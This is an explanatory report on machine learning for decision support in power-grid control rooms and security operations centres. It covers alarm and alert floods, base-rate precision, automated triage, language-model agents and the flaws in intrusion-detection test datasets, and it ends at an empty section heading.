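# Machine learning for decision support in power grids and cyber defence: reliability, validation and human oversight

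## How control rooms and security centres use machine learning

Decision support software gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides whether to act. In electric power and cyber defence, a growing share of this software uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to past data and then use it to predict, sort or advise on new cases. Its users are grid operators, who run the grid from a control room, and analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

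Operators and analysts both face more data than anyone could read, most of it routine, and occasionally have only minutes to respond to something important. In both jobs, a wrong action can do as much damage as a missed one. But an operator can often check advice against physics, because a computer can use the laws of electric circuits to calculate in advance how opening a switch will change the power flows. An analyst has no such equations for the intentions of the person behind a login, who may be trying to look harmless. Both jobs involve operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A power company's operators need OT to run the grid, and its SOC has to defend it.

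### From a lost line to an instruction

Sensors in substations measure voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers. A control system collects the readings every few seconds and displays them to the operator, together with alarms, which are warnings that a reading has crossed a limit or that a device has changed state. Some readings arrive late, a few are badly wrong, and parts of the grid have no sensor at all. Control rooms therefore run state estimation, a calculation of the most likely condition of the whole grid from imperfect measurements. The unknowns, written x, are the size and phase angle of the voltage at every node of the network. For each measurement zᵢ, circuit theory gives the value hᵢ(x) that the sensor ought to show if the grid were in condition x. The standard method picks the x that minimises

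J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the typical error of sensor i, so that accurate sensors count for more. A well-instrumented grid has more measurements than unknowns, and the surplus helps to expose a reading that disagrees with its neighbours.

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. A contingency is the possible loss of a grid component, such as a line or a generator. The program removes components one at a time in simulation, recalculates the flows and lists every limit the grid would then break. Operators need the list because the N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component.

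In an illustrative case, line A carries 400 megawatts (MW) and a neighbouring line, B, carries 500 MW. If A trips, meaning its breakers open and take it out of service, 60 per cent of its flow shifts to B, which then carries 500 + 0.6 × 400 = 740 MW. B can carry 700 MW indefinitely and 800 MW for fifteen minutes. Beyond those limits, the metal heats, stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath. The operator has already seen the 740 MW result in the contingency analysis and accepted it, because it is below the fifteen-minute limit and leaves time for a remedy.

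Then lightning trips A. Alarms arrive for the open breakers and for the overload on B, and the operator has about fifteen minutes. The operator can lower the output of a power station on the sending side of B and raise the output of another on the receiving side. If each megawatt moved takes 0.4 MW off B, moving 100 MW brings B back to 700 MW. That ends the overload but does not restore N-1 security. Suppose a third line, C, now carries 300 MW, half of which would move to B if C failed as well. B would jump from 700 to 850 MW, above even its short-term limit. The operator therefore has to bring B down to 650 MW, which means moving 225 MW of generation rather than 100. The operator runs contingency analysis again on the planned action, then sends the instruction to the power stations and watches the flow fall.

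### From an alert to a locked account

At 02:40 an engineer's account logs in to a power company's remote-access service from a country where the engineer has never worked. A detector, a program that reads login records as they arrive, compares the login with the account's history. It may apply a fixed rule ("new country, outside working hours") or use a trained model that scores how unusual the combination of place, hour and device is. If the login matches the rule, or its score crosses a threshold the SOC has chosen, the detector adds an alert, the security counterpart of an alarm, to a queue.

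An analyst opens the alert and begins triage, deciding whether to close it or pass it on for closer investigation. Most of the work is searching logs. The analyst checks whether the login passed the second check on the engineer's phone, whether the laptop has connected before, and whether the network address belongs to a commercial privacy service, which would explain the foreign country. The analyst also checks whether the account was then used to read its mail, or to copy files and try to reach a server that the engineer never uses. A phone call might settle the matter, but it would wake someone.

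If the answers look suspicious, the security operations centre can end the session, reset the password or disconnect the laptop from the network. Each step can disrupt legitimate work, and the disruption is much more serious when the account has access to operational technology, since locking out the wrong engineer during a storm could delay the repair of a substation. The analyst rarely has evidence as clear as a reading of 740 MW against a limit of 700 MW, because an intruder using a stolen password and a stolen session leaves nearly the same records as the account's owner.

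### What the tools give the person

Tools for control rooms and security centres differ in how much work they leave to people, from a number that the operator must interpret to a finished case with a proposed verdict. The investigations in the last row of the table come from language-model agents, which are large language models that call tools and use the results to determine the next step.

| The tool gives | In a control room | In a security operations centre |
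|---|---|---|
| A forecast | Demand, or wind and solar output, over the coming hours | Which software flaws attackers will probably exploit soon |
| A warning | A measurement or price that does not fit the usual pattern | A login that departs from the account's history |
| A ranking | The equipment most in need of maintenance | The alerts most likely to be real attacks |
| A recommended action | A shift of generation that relieves a line | Locking an account or isolating a computer |
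| An investigation | An assessment of a planned outage, with the records behind it | A written case on an alert, with the log entries behind it |

Forecasting is the most established of these uses. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, has tools that predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the tools update every hour and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. They average the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The tools can forecast the batteries' likely charge at six in the evening, but the operator still has to decide whether to hold more generation in reserve.

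ERCOT's staff are developing a detector to replace the fixed rules that check for false electricity prices, which faulty input data sometimes cause. The existing check is slow enough that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new detector combines statistical tests with several learned models. The staff report that in early results it is faster and better at finding the cause of an error, but they do not give a rate of missed errors or false warnings.

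Utilities use rankings mostly away from the control desk. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists prioritising maintenance and forecasting demand among the main uses at utilities. Uneven outputs and the difficulty of auditing them limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Ranking is central to the work of a SOC because the order of the queue determines which alerts an analyst reaches before the shift ends.

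A few control rooms have systems that recommend actions. In China, State Grid Jiaxing, a city power company in Zhejiang province, uses a system called Qihang for its distribution network, the lower-voltage lines that feed homes and businesses. Qihang detects anomalies, places automated voice calls and prepares work orders. China Daily (2025) reports that at 8:19 on 30 July 2025, about four hours after Typhoon Co-may made landfall, a dispatcher (operator) handled a tripped line with Qihang's help. The article omits what Qihang advised and whether the dispatcher changed anything. The company says Qihang cut the time dispatchers spend looking up information by 30 per cent and raised the efficiency of critical operations by more than 40 per cent in a pilot in the city of Pinghu, but it does not define "efficiency". In Europe, a tool called GridOptions offers operators alternative plans for relieving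 overloaded lines up to a day ahead.

The best-documented language-model agents are in California. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, must check every request to take a line or a generator out of service. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan announced a pilot in which a language model would look for anomalies in new requests and suggest next steps, while operators kept the final decision. The vendor, OATI, began with several months of listening sessions, and more than 200 California ISO staff were involved, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The organisation's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025 (Mainzer, 2025, *California ISO 2025 year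 in review*), but the system was in production by the middle of 2026.

That last report, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, comes from the vendor and is a summary of a 2026 engineering panel by Khuhro, an OATI executive. It describes one agent that writes a nightly report on the next day's outages, another that answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third that monitors critical outages as conditions change. Staff receive more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day, which take about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. Khuhro gives no figures for accuracy. A reviewer who starts the day with a finished report needs to know both the share of flagged requests that really had a fault and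 the share of faulty requests that the agents passed as sound.

On the same panel, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities, distinguished tools that automate a process, such as writing reports or preparing studies, from tools that help a person choose an action. He said that confusing the two often leads to disappointment. Much of the outage work in California is process automation done the night before, which is easier than advising an operator who has fifteen minutes to unload line B. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is designing agents to give that kind of advice. Its researcher Alex Anderson described an agent that follows an operator's own steps. It looks for overloads and voltage problems, traces the path the power is taking, checks what the generators can still do, then reruns contingency analysis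 on the proposed remedy. The agent uses conventional software for the electrical calculations instead of having the language model produce the numbers. NREL, another US national laboratory, has a control-room language model called eGridGPT, and *Large Language Model-based Power Dispatch Agent* (2026) surveys possible tasks for such agents and the obstacles to using them.

### How far adoption has gone

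Surveys of the field are few and already somewhat dated. Between late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people, 58 of them from system operators, about the uses of machine learning and the barriers to it. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts, and the similar number suggests that the two surveys may overlap. Its main conclusion is that system operators need to change how they develop software if they want to adopt AI faster without lowering their testing and safety standards. Both surveys predate current language-model agents, and people who answer a survey on machine learning are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

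ERCOT reports several obstacles to using machine learning. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach. It has hired for knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build models. Security standards for critical infrastructure limit its use of cloud computing. ERCOT lists real-time advice from language models as a possible future use, including advice on when to disconnect customers in an emergency. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to support operators in real time.

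Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) collected data from the companies that run European distribution networks to see how they are applying the European Union's AI Act and to find the gaps.

China's planning commission has set a target of having at least five specialised large language models deeply embedded in the power sector and other fields by 2027, according to Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports a newer pilot in the province where Qihang runs. Current practice looks more modest than the target. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national project for coordinating small power sources, told Dialogue Earth that AI in dispatch mostly assists decisions, because current law cannot assign responsibility for a tool's errors. The economist Zhang Shuwei objected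 that better prediction does not settle who should go without power when demand is 1,000 units and supply is 800, because that is a value judgement.

### Where advice ends and control begins

Power grids have relied on automatic control for decades. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second without human involvement. In decision support, by contrast, a person considers the software's output and decides what action to take.

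The fullest attempt to map that boundary for critical infrastructure comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe three ways of dividing the work:

- **AI-assisted full human control.** The software gathers and combines information and may propose decisions. Only the person carries them out.
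- **Joint decision-making.** Person and software can each observe, decide and act, so each must know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI-based control.** The software performs simple, self-contained functions by itself and the person directs them. If something fails, control has to fall back to a more manual level.

They argue that no single division suits every task. Besides these modes, they want the software to state its uncertainty and keep a record that others can audit, someone to monitor its behaviour continuously, and a regulatory check to test decisions against agreed measures. The interface should also help operators learn, for example by letting them compare their own plan with the software's or by showing them habits in their own decisions. Comparing GridOptions with this scheme, they found that it offers only the first mode and still lacks measures of uncertainty and robustness.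 They recommend adding the other modes only after the tool has proved reliable. The framework is a design proposal, and the comparison covers the tool's features but includes no trial with operators, so neither shows that a tool built this way leads to better decisions.

Software that carries out a recommendation unless someone objects within, say, sixty seconds is harder to classify. A person can still intervene, and a vendor might well call it decision support. A simple test is whether the action goes ahead if nobody responds. If it does, the tool is an automatic controller with a veto; otherwise it is advisory.

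Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and the operator has time to examine 800 and stops every wrong one among them, which is an optimistic assumption. Under a veto rule, where actions go ahead unless the operator stops them, the other 200 proceed unexamined, and about 10 of them are wrong. If each action needs approval, those 10 errors are avoided, but 190 sound actions are delayed or never taken. The veto rule is therefore better only if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as delaying or missing a sound one. Even this calculation overstates the case for the veto rule, because operators are most likely to run out of time when several things go wrong at once, and trained models tend to be least reliable in unusual conditions.

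Grid control rooms and security operations centres (SOCs) can reasonably set different limits on what software does without human approval. Locking an office account by mistake overnight may require only an apology in the morning, while leaving an intruder inside for another hour may do far more harm, so a SOC has grounds for letting software lock such accounts automatically. A control room has weaker grounds for automatic disconnection, because cutting off a town by mistake would be much more serious. A SOC triage tool that closes alerts before an analyst sees them is also a form of automatic control, even if nobody describes it that way.

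### What makes these settings hard for machine learning

Models learn from examples, but the cases that matter most are rare in both power grids and cyber defence. Engineers design the grid so that serious disturbances seldom happen, and most unusual logins have an innocent explanation. Grid engineers can partly make up for the lack of examples by simulating failures that have never occurred, because the equations that describe the grid hold for those too. Security teams can stage attacks on their own systems, but these reflect the kinds of attack the defenders can already imagine.

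Grid operators and security analysts both work to short deadlines. The operator knows in advance that there are fifteen minutes to act on line B, because that limit depends on how quickly the metal heats. A security analyst does not know how long it will be before an intruder takes the next step, or whether the intruder has already taken it.

Problems also spread in both power grids and computer networks. If line B trips, its 740 MW move to other lines, which may then overload. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say such cascades are why one congested line can lead to a large-scale blackout. In a computer network, an intrusion spreads through shared passwords and trusted connections. A model that judges each line or login separately can be right about nearly all of them and still miss the sequence that causes the harm.

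Advice for grid operators must respect hard physical limits. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and a remedy that leaves equipment even slightly above its limit has failed, however small the model's average error. Security advice faces such limits only where it affects operational technology (OT), for instance when blocking a suspicious command would leave a pump or breaker in a dangerous position.

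Opponents who adapt to a model are mainly a problem for cyber defence, since the weather that grid operators forecast does not respond to the forecast. Attackers can obtain the same detection products as their targets, test their methods against them, and adjust until their logins are scored as normal. Grid operators face the same problem if someone breaks into the systems that carry their measurements, because the attacker may then manipulate the state estimate.

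## False alarms when real emergencies and attacks are rare

Almost every login to a power company's computers is legitimate. A detector can therefore judge nearly all of them correctly and still fill an analyst's queue with false alerts, because a small error rate on a very large number of harmless logins produces more alerts than the few real attacks do. The size of the problem depends on four quantities:

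- The base rate, b, is the share of all events that are real attacks or, on the grid, real emergencies.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of attacks that trigger an alert. The remainder, 1 − d, is the false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

### From the base rate to precision

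Out of N events, bN are attacks, and dbN of those trigger alerts. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless, and f(1 − b)N of them trigger alerts too. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives a form of Bayes' theorem:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company logs 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

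| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |

Precision is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or 1.9 per cent, so an analyst has to open about fifty alerts to find one malicious event. Catching every malicious event would raise precision only to 2.0 per cent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to about 17 per cent. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only one in 50,000 harmless events. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, since a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998 per cent of events correctly.

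The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which expands a 1999 conference paper. The fallacy is to assume that if a detector catches 99 per cent of intrusions, 99 per cent of its alerts are correct. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. Several detectors with results published at the time had rates ten to a thousand times higher, although the best came close. Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, and it also depends on what counts as an event. If software groups the records in tens, the same site has 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 2 per cent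 of alerts are correct with or without grouping, but grouping reduces the number of false alerts an analyst must read each day from 1,000 to 100.

False alarms are much less of a problem in some grid tasks. If 14 of the 700 or so outage requests that California ISO receives each day contained a fault, a checker that found 90 per cent of the faults and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound requests would produce about 13 true warnings and 34 false ones. Its precision would be 27 per cent, even though its false-positive rate is fifty times that of the security detector above.

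Combining several weak signals can also overcome a low base rate. If two detectors like the one in the table made errors independently, and the SOC looked only at events that both flagged, the false-positive rate would fall to one in a million and precision would rise to 95 per cent, while detection would fall only to 98 per cent. Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, however, because harmless events such as unannounced security tests resemble attacks and trigger all of them. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines alerts in a company with more than 50,000 employees, and the model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. An attack that triggered no alert would not count as a miss for such a model.

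### What security centres have measured

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Other practitioners' estimates varied widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were.

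The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two things. One is a detector error, where the tool reports something that did not happen. The other is a benign trigger, where the rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided to keep. Most of the analysts' "99 per cent" were benign triggers. Some cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

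Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained 115 million network alerts from the nine-person security operations centre (SOC) of a US supercomputing centre. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, they sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
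| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The precision of this alert stream is 0.01 per cent if only alerts about successful attacks count as correct, and at least 27 per cent if alerts about failed attempts count too, so a vendor and a customer could honestly quote different figures. The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from a single compromised database server.

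Hired security testers caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up without documenting it. Yang and colleagues also counted 2.6 million logging failures as benign triggers, which is a loose use of the term. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organisations will have a different mix. Despite the large number of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from the network alerts.

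One large customer of a security company received 38 million to 82 million alerts a day (*Carbon Filter*, 2024).

Detector errors and benign triggers need different remedies. A better model can reduce detector errors, but it cannot learn from network traffic alone that the company hired the people scanning its servers. The SOC needs that information from colleagues and often does not get it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a burst of strange traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, even though the networking team sat at the next desk. An SOC can exempt known scanners from its rules, but the exemption then also covers an intruder who takes over one of those machines.

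### Alarm floods on the grid

The loss of line A sets off a burst of alarms from every relay, breaker and voltage reading it affects. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Nearly all the alarms are true, but after the first few, most add no new information. If sixty arrive and the operator spends ten seconds on each, reading them takes ten of the fifteen minutes available for line B.

The operator needs software that groups alarms by cause; a more precise detector would not help here. Such grouping is feasible because contingency analysis has already used the grid's equations to calculate which readings should change when A trips. The software should put any alarm that does not fit the calculated pattern, such as one for a breaker that failed to open, at the top of the list.

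Security operations centres (SOCs) also get floods of alerts. In Yang and colleagues' data, 1,069 of the 1,101 alerts from the compromised database server recorded the same kind of login attempt. Grouping similar alerts saves time but can discard evidence. The monitoring tool at the centre the researchers studied merges all the scans from one source into a single alert and omits the list of targets, so they could initially identify a target in only 52 per cent of alerts.

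Grid operators face the base-rate problem when a model predicts emergencies instead of reporting events. A model that checks for approaching instability every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. With five real emergencies a year and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would give about 1,050 false warnings, or about three a day, and its precision would be below 0.5 per cent. The operator can at least test each warning with a conventional simulation.

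### Alert fatigue

People who receive mostly false alerts start to respond more slowly, check less and dismiss more. Because of this alert fatigue, a detector's false-positive rate also affects how many attacks the SOC misses. The detector in the first example catches 99 per cent of malicious events, but if tired analysts wrongly dismiss 30 per cent of its real alerts, the SOC catches only 69 per cent. A less sensitive detector might catch 90 per cent and raise a tenth as many false alerts. If analysts then recognised 95 per cent of its real alerts, the SOC would catch about 86 per cent.

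These percentages are illustrative. When Axelsson wrote, there had been no experiments on security staff, so the paper drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device even if well under half of its alarms were false.

The 2013 breach at the US retailer Target is the usual example from security. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool flagged the attackers' malware, and the company's security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Security staff had also turned off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team may have been sceptical of the alert, which is plausible but hard to confirm afterwards.

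### Setting the threshold from the costs

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks and adds false alerts. The right setting depends on what each kind of error costs.

Let M be the harm from a missed attack and F the cost of acting on a false alert, and assume that acting on a real one prevents the harm. If an alert has probability p of being real, ignoring it costs pM on average, while acting on it costs (1 − p)F. Acting is cheaper when

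p > F / (F + M)

If a fifteen-minute investigation costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000, an alert is worth investigating when p, the probability that it signals a real attack, exceeds 0.02 per cent. The alerts in the first example have a precision of 1.9 per cent, well above this threshold. But if locking out the wrong engineer during a storm costs $5,000, locking the account is worthwhile only when p exceeds 4.8 per cent. The same alert therefore justifies an investigation but not an automatic lock.

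The base rate enters when the SOC applies this rule to a single event. The evidence in the event must be more likely under an attack than under harmless activity by a factor of at least

((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

With the figures above, the factor is 50,000 × 0.0002, or 10. If attacks became ten times rarer, the evidence would have to be ten times stronger.

Staff time usually runs out before investigating more alerts stops being worthwhile by this calculation. Investigating 1,020 alerts for fifteen minutes each takes 255 hours, or about 32 eight-hour shifts every day. An SOC with five analysts can investigate only 160 a day, so it has to raise the alert threshold until they can handle the queue. Each false alert then costs more than $20, because it may keep an analyst from reaching a real one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which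 acting on every signal is too expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

M is also hard to estimate, and a detector's score is often not a true probability. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a proposal to give analysts calibrated probabilities and cost-based thresholds, but the proposal's developers evaluated it on a public data set.

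### Ranking alerts and closing them automatically

Vendors and researchers often reply that low precision does not matter if a second model puts the likely attacks first and closes the other alerts. The best evidence for this comes from Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many customers. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation. Its main inputs are the analysts' recent decisions, such as how often they investigated the same kind of alert for the same customer over the past day, week and month. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest.

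Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. To measure its misses, Sophos had analysts review a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, with every alert category represented. The false-negative rate was 1.36 per cent, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident produced other alerts that AACT did not close, so the share of incidents missed was lower.

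This is a substantial reduction in real operation, but the base rate was much higher than Axelsson's. Earlier filters had already removed duplicates and obvious noise, and analysts investigated 13 per cent of the alerts in a six-month data set. An investigated alert is not necessarily an attack. If AACT achieved the same two rates on the 1,020 alerts in the first example, about 398 would remain, and precision would rise only from 1.9 to 4.9 per cent.

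The miss rate also measures agreement with analysts, who make mistakes. AACT missed both incidents because it copied the wrong labels analysts had given earlier alerts. If an analyst repeats such a mistake when checking the sample, the 1.36 per cent rate does not include the miss.

On public data from simulated attacks, AACT cut the alert queue by 95 per cent but missed 9 per cent of malicious alerts. A simple rule based on how often each type of alert had been malicious missed 12 per cent for the same reduction. Turcotte and colleagues assumed in this test that an analyst labels every alert correctly within 16 minutes, which gives the model a steady supply of correct labels.

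A model without that supply did much worse on alerts from the same collection. In *CT0* (2026), a security model ranked groups of alerts by their type and rough counts, on the assumption that analysts could review the top quarter. That quarter included only 6.0 per cent of the groups that belonged to attacks, compared with 42.4 per cent when groups were ranked by number of alerts. Random selection would have included about 25 per cent, so the model ranked attacks lower than chance would have.

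Closing alerts automatically can also do more harm than good. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation with 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, with 76 reviews a day and a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model isolated or closed high-confidence cases, reviews fell to six a day and the median time to 8.9 minutes, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. About two of the model's 16 actions a day affected harmless users or machines. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests language-model triage on 1,247 alerts. Such triage raises further questions about evidence, but the same arithmetic of misses and false alerts applies.

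### Ranking software flaws

SOCs and maintenance teams face a similar problem with newly published software flaws, because they cannot repair them all and attackers use only a few. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the total for 2026 at 100,222 by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI, according to the security company VulnCheck. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

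When the number of flaws doubles but the share that attackers exploit stays the same, a ranking tool's precision does not change, but it selects twice as many flaws and misses twice as many exploited ones. For example, if attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws, a tool that selects 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest will select 3,095 flaws, about a fifth of them exploited, and miss 70 exploited ones. With 100,000 flaws, 1,400 of them exploited, the same tool will select 6,190 and miss 140.

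A ranking tool needs features that distinguish exploited flaws from the rest, and discovery by AI is apparently not one of them. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. The base rate also depends on the source. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, while Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

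Even a perfect ranking of new flaws would sometimes come too late to prevent the first attacks. For 23 per cent of the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's list, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. In operational technology, repairing a flaw may also mean taking equipment out of service. Acting on a false warning is then more disruptive, so operators need stronger evidence before they act.

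Many organisations first repair the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. This rule has high precision, but it can miss many exploited flaws. In November 2026 VulnCheck, which maintains a competing list, set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a medical records system. Attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports eight exploited flaws over the following weeks, none of which was on the government's list by 4 December.

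## What a test score shows about performance in service

The detection and false-positive rates in the calculations above have to come from a test. Engineers usually collect past cases whose correct answers, or labels, they know. They train a model on some of the cases and score it on the rest. A buyer then reasons that the tool passed its test, so it will work in service. That argument needs four premises:

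1. The test cases resemble those the tool will meet in service.
2. The labels are right.
3. Nothing in the data gave the answers away.
4. The score measures what matters to the people who will use the tool.

Security researchers have documented failures of all four. The main difficulty on the grid is that there are very few severe events to test on.

### Whether the test cases resemble service

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that intrusion detection is a difficult task for machine learning. Trained models are good at recognising activity similar to their training data, but defenders most want to find attacks that nobody has seen before. Real network traffic is also far more varied than laboratory traffic.

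Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. The most common, at least partly present in 90 per cent of the papers, was data that did not represent the real problem well. They also re-examined a recording of malicious software spreading through a network of three PCs and nine smart devices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a well-known neural detector caught 88.2 per cent of the malicious traffic. A simple rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6 per cent. The attack flooded the network, and harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began, so the recording could not show whether the neural detector would find a quieter attack.

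Unfamiliar attacks are still a problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on six families of simulated attack, such as password guessing and botnet traffic. Two of the detectors, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Zaro set each detector to flag 1 per cent of harmless connections, then retrained them with one family left out at a time and measured how much of the missing family they caught.

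| Detector | Attacks caught, all families in training | Attacks caught, family left out (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

A buyer who saw only the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer one detector to another. Some researchers imitate new attacks by slightly altering known ones. When Zaro tried this, detection stayed between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent even with the most effective realistic alterations, so altered copies are a poor substitute for new attack families. The attack families left out still came from the same simulated network, and a different network would differ in further ways.

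Other recent studies tested detectors on a different network's data. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest classified 95.08 per cent of cases correctly on one dataset and 99.79 per cent on another, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers trained it on one and tested it on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which four nearly perfect classifiers did no better than chance on related datasets.

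### Whether the labels are right

CICIDS2017 is one of the most widely used datasets for testing intrusion detectors. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made it by running attack tools against a test network over five days. It contains about 2.8 million flows, each summarising one network connection. The institute labelled a flow malicious if it ran between an attacking machine and its victim during the hours of an attack, without checking its contents.

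Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined the raw traffic and found that many of these flows contained no attack. In the botnet traffic, for example, the controlling machine had refused two out of three connections from the infected machines. When the researchers counted only flows in which the attacker sent data, and repaired other faults, the number of botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738, and the number labelled as cross-site scripting, an attack on websites, fell from 652 to 27. The software that built the flows had also ended many of them too early and turned their last few packets into separate flows with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset.

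Engelen and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on the original and the corrected data. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a number from 0 to 1. The overall score was 0.99 both times, but the score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to suspect the labels.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* also reports duplicated and misordered packets, as well as attacks that the dataset's makers carried out but did not label correctly. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users have reported many such errors in both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Researchers have since released corrected versions, and Zaro used one. Three of the four detectors still missed most attacks from unfamiliar families, so correcting the labels had not made the test a good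 predictor of performance against new attacks.

A SOC that tests a tool on its own alerts depends on its analysts for the labels. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that labels arrive only after an analyst has reviewed the alert. Alerts that nobody opens are never labelled, and analysts' mistakes become wrong labels, as happened with the Sophos triage model.

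### Whether the data gave the answers away

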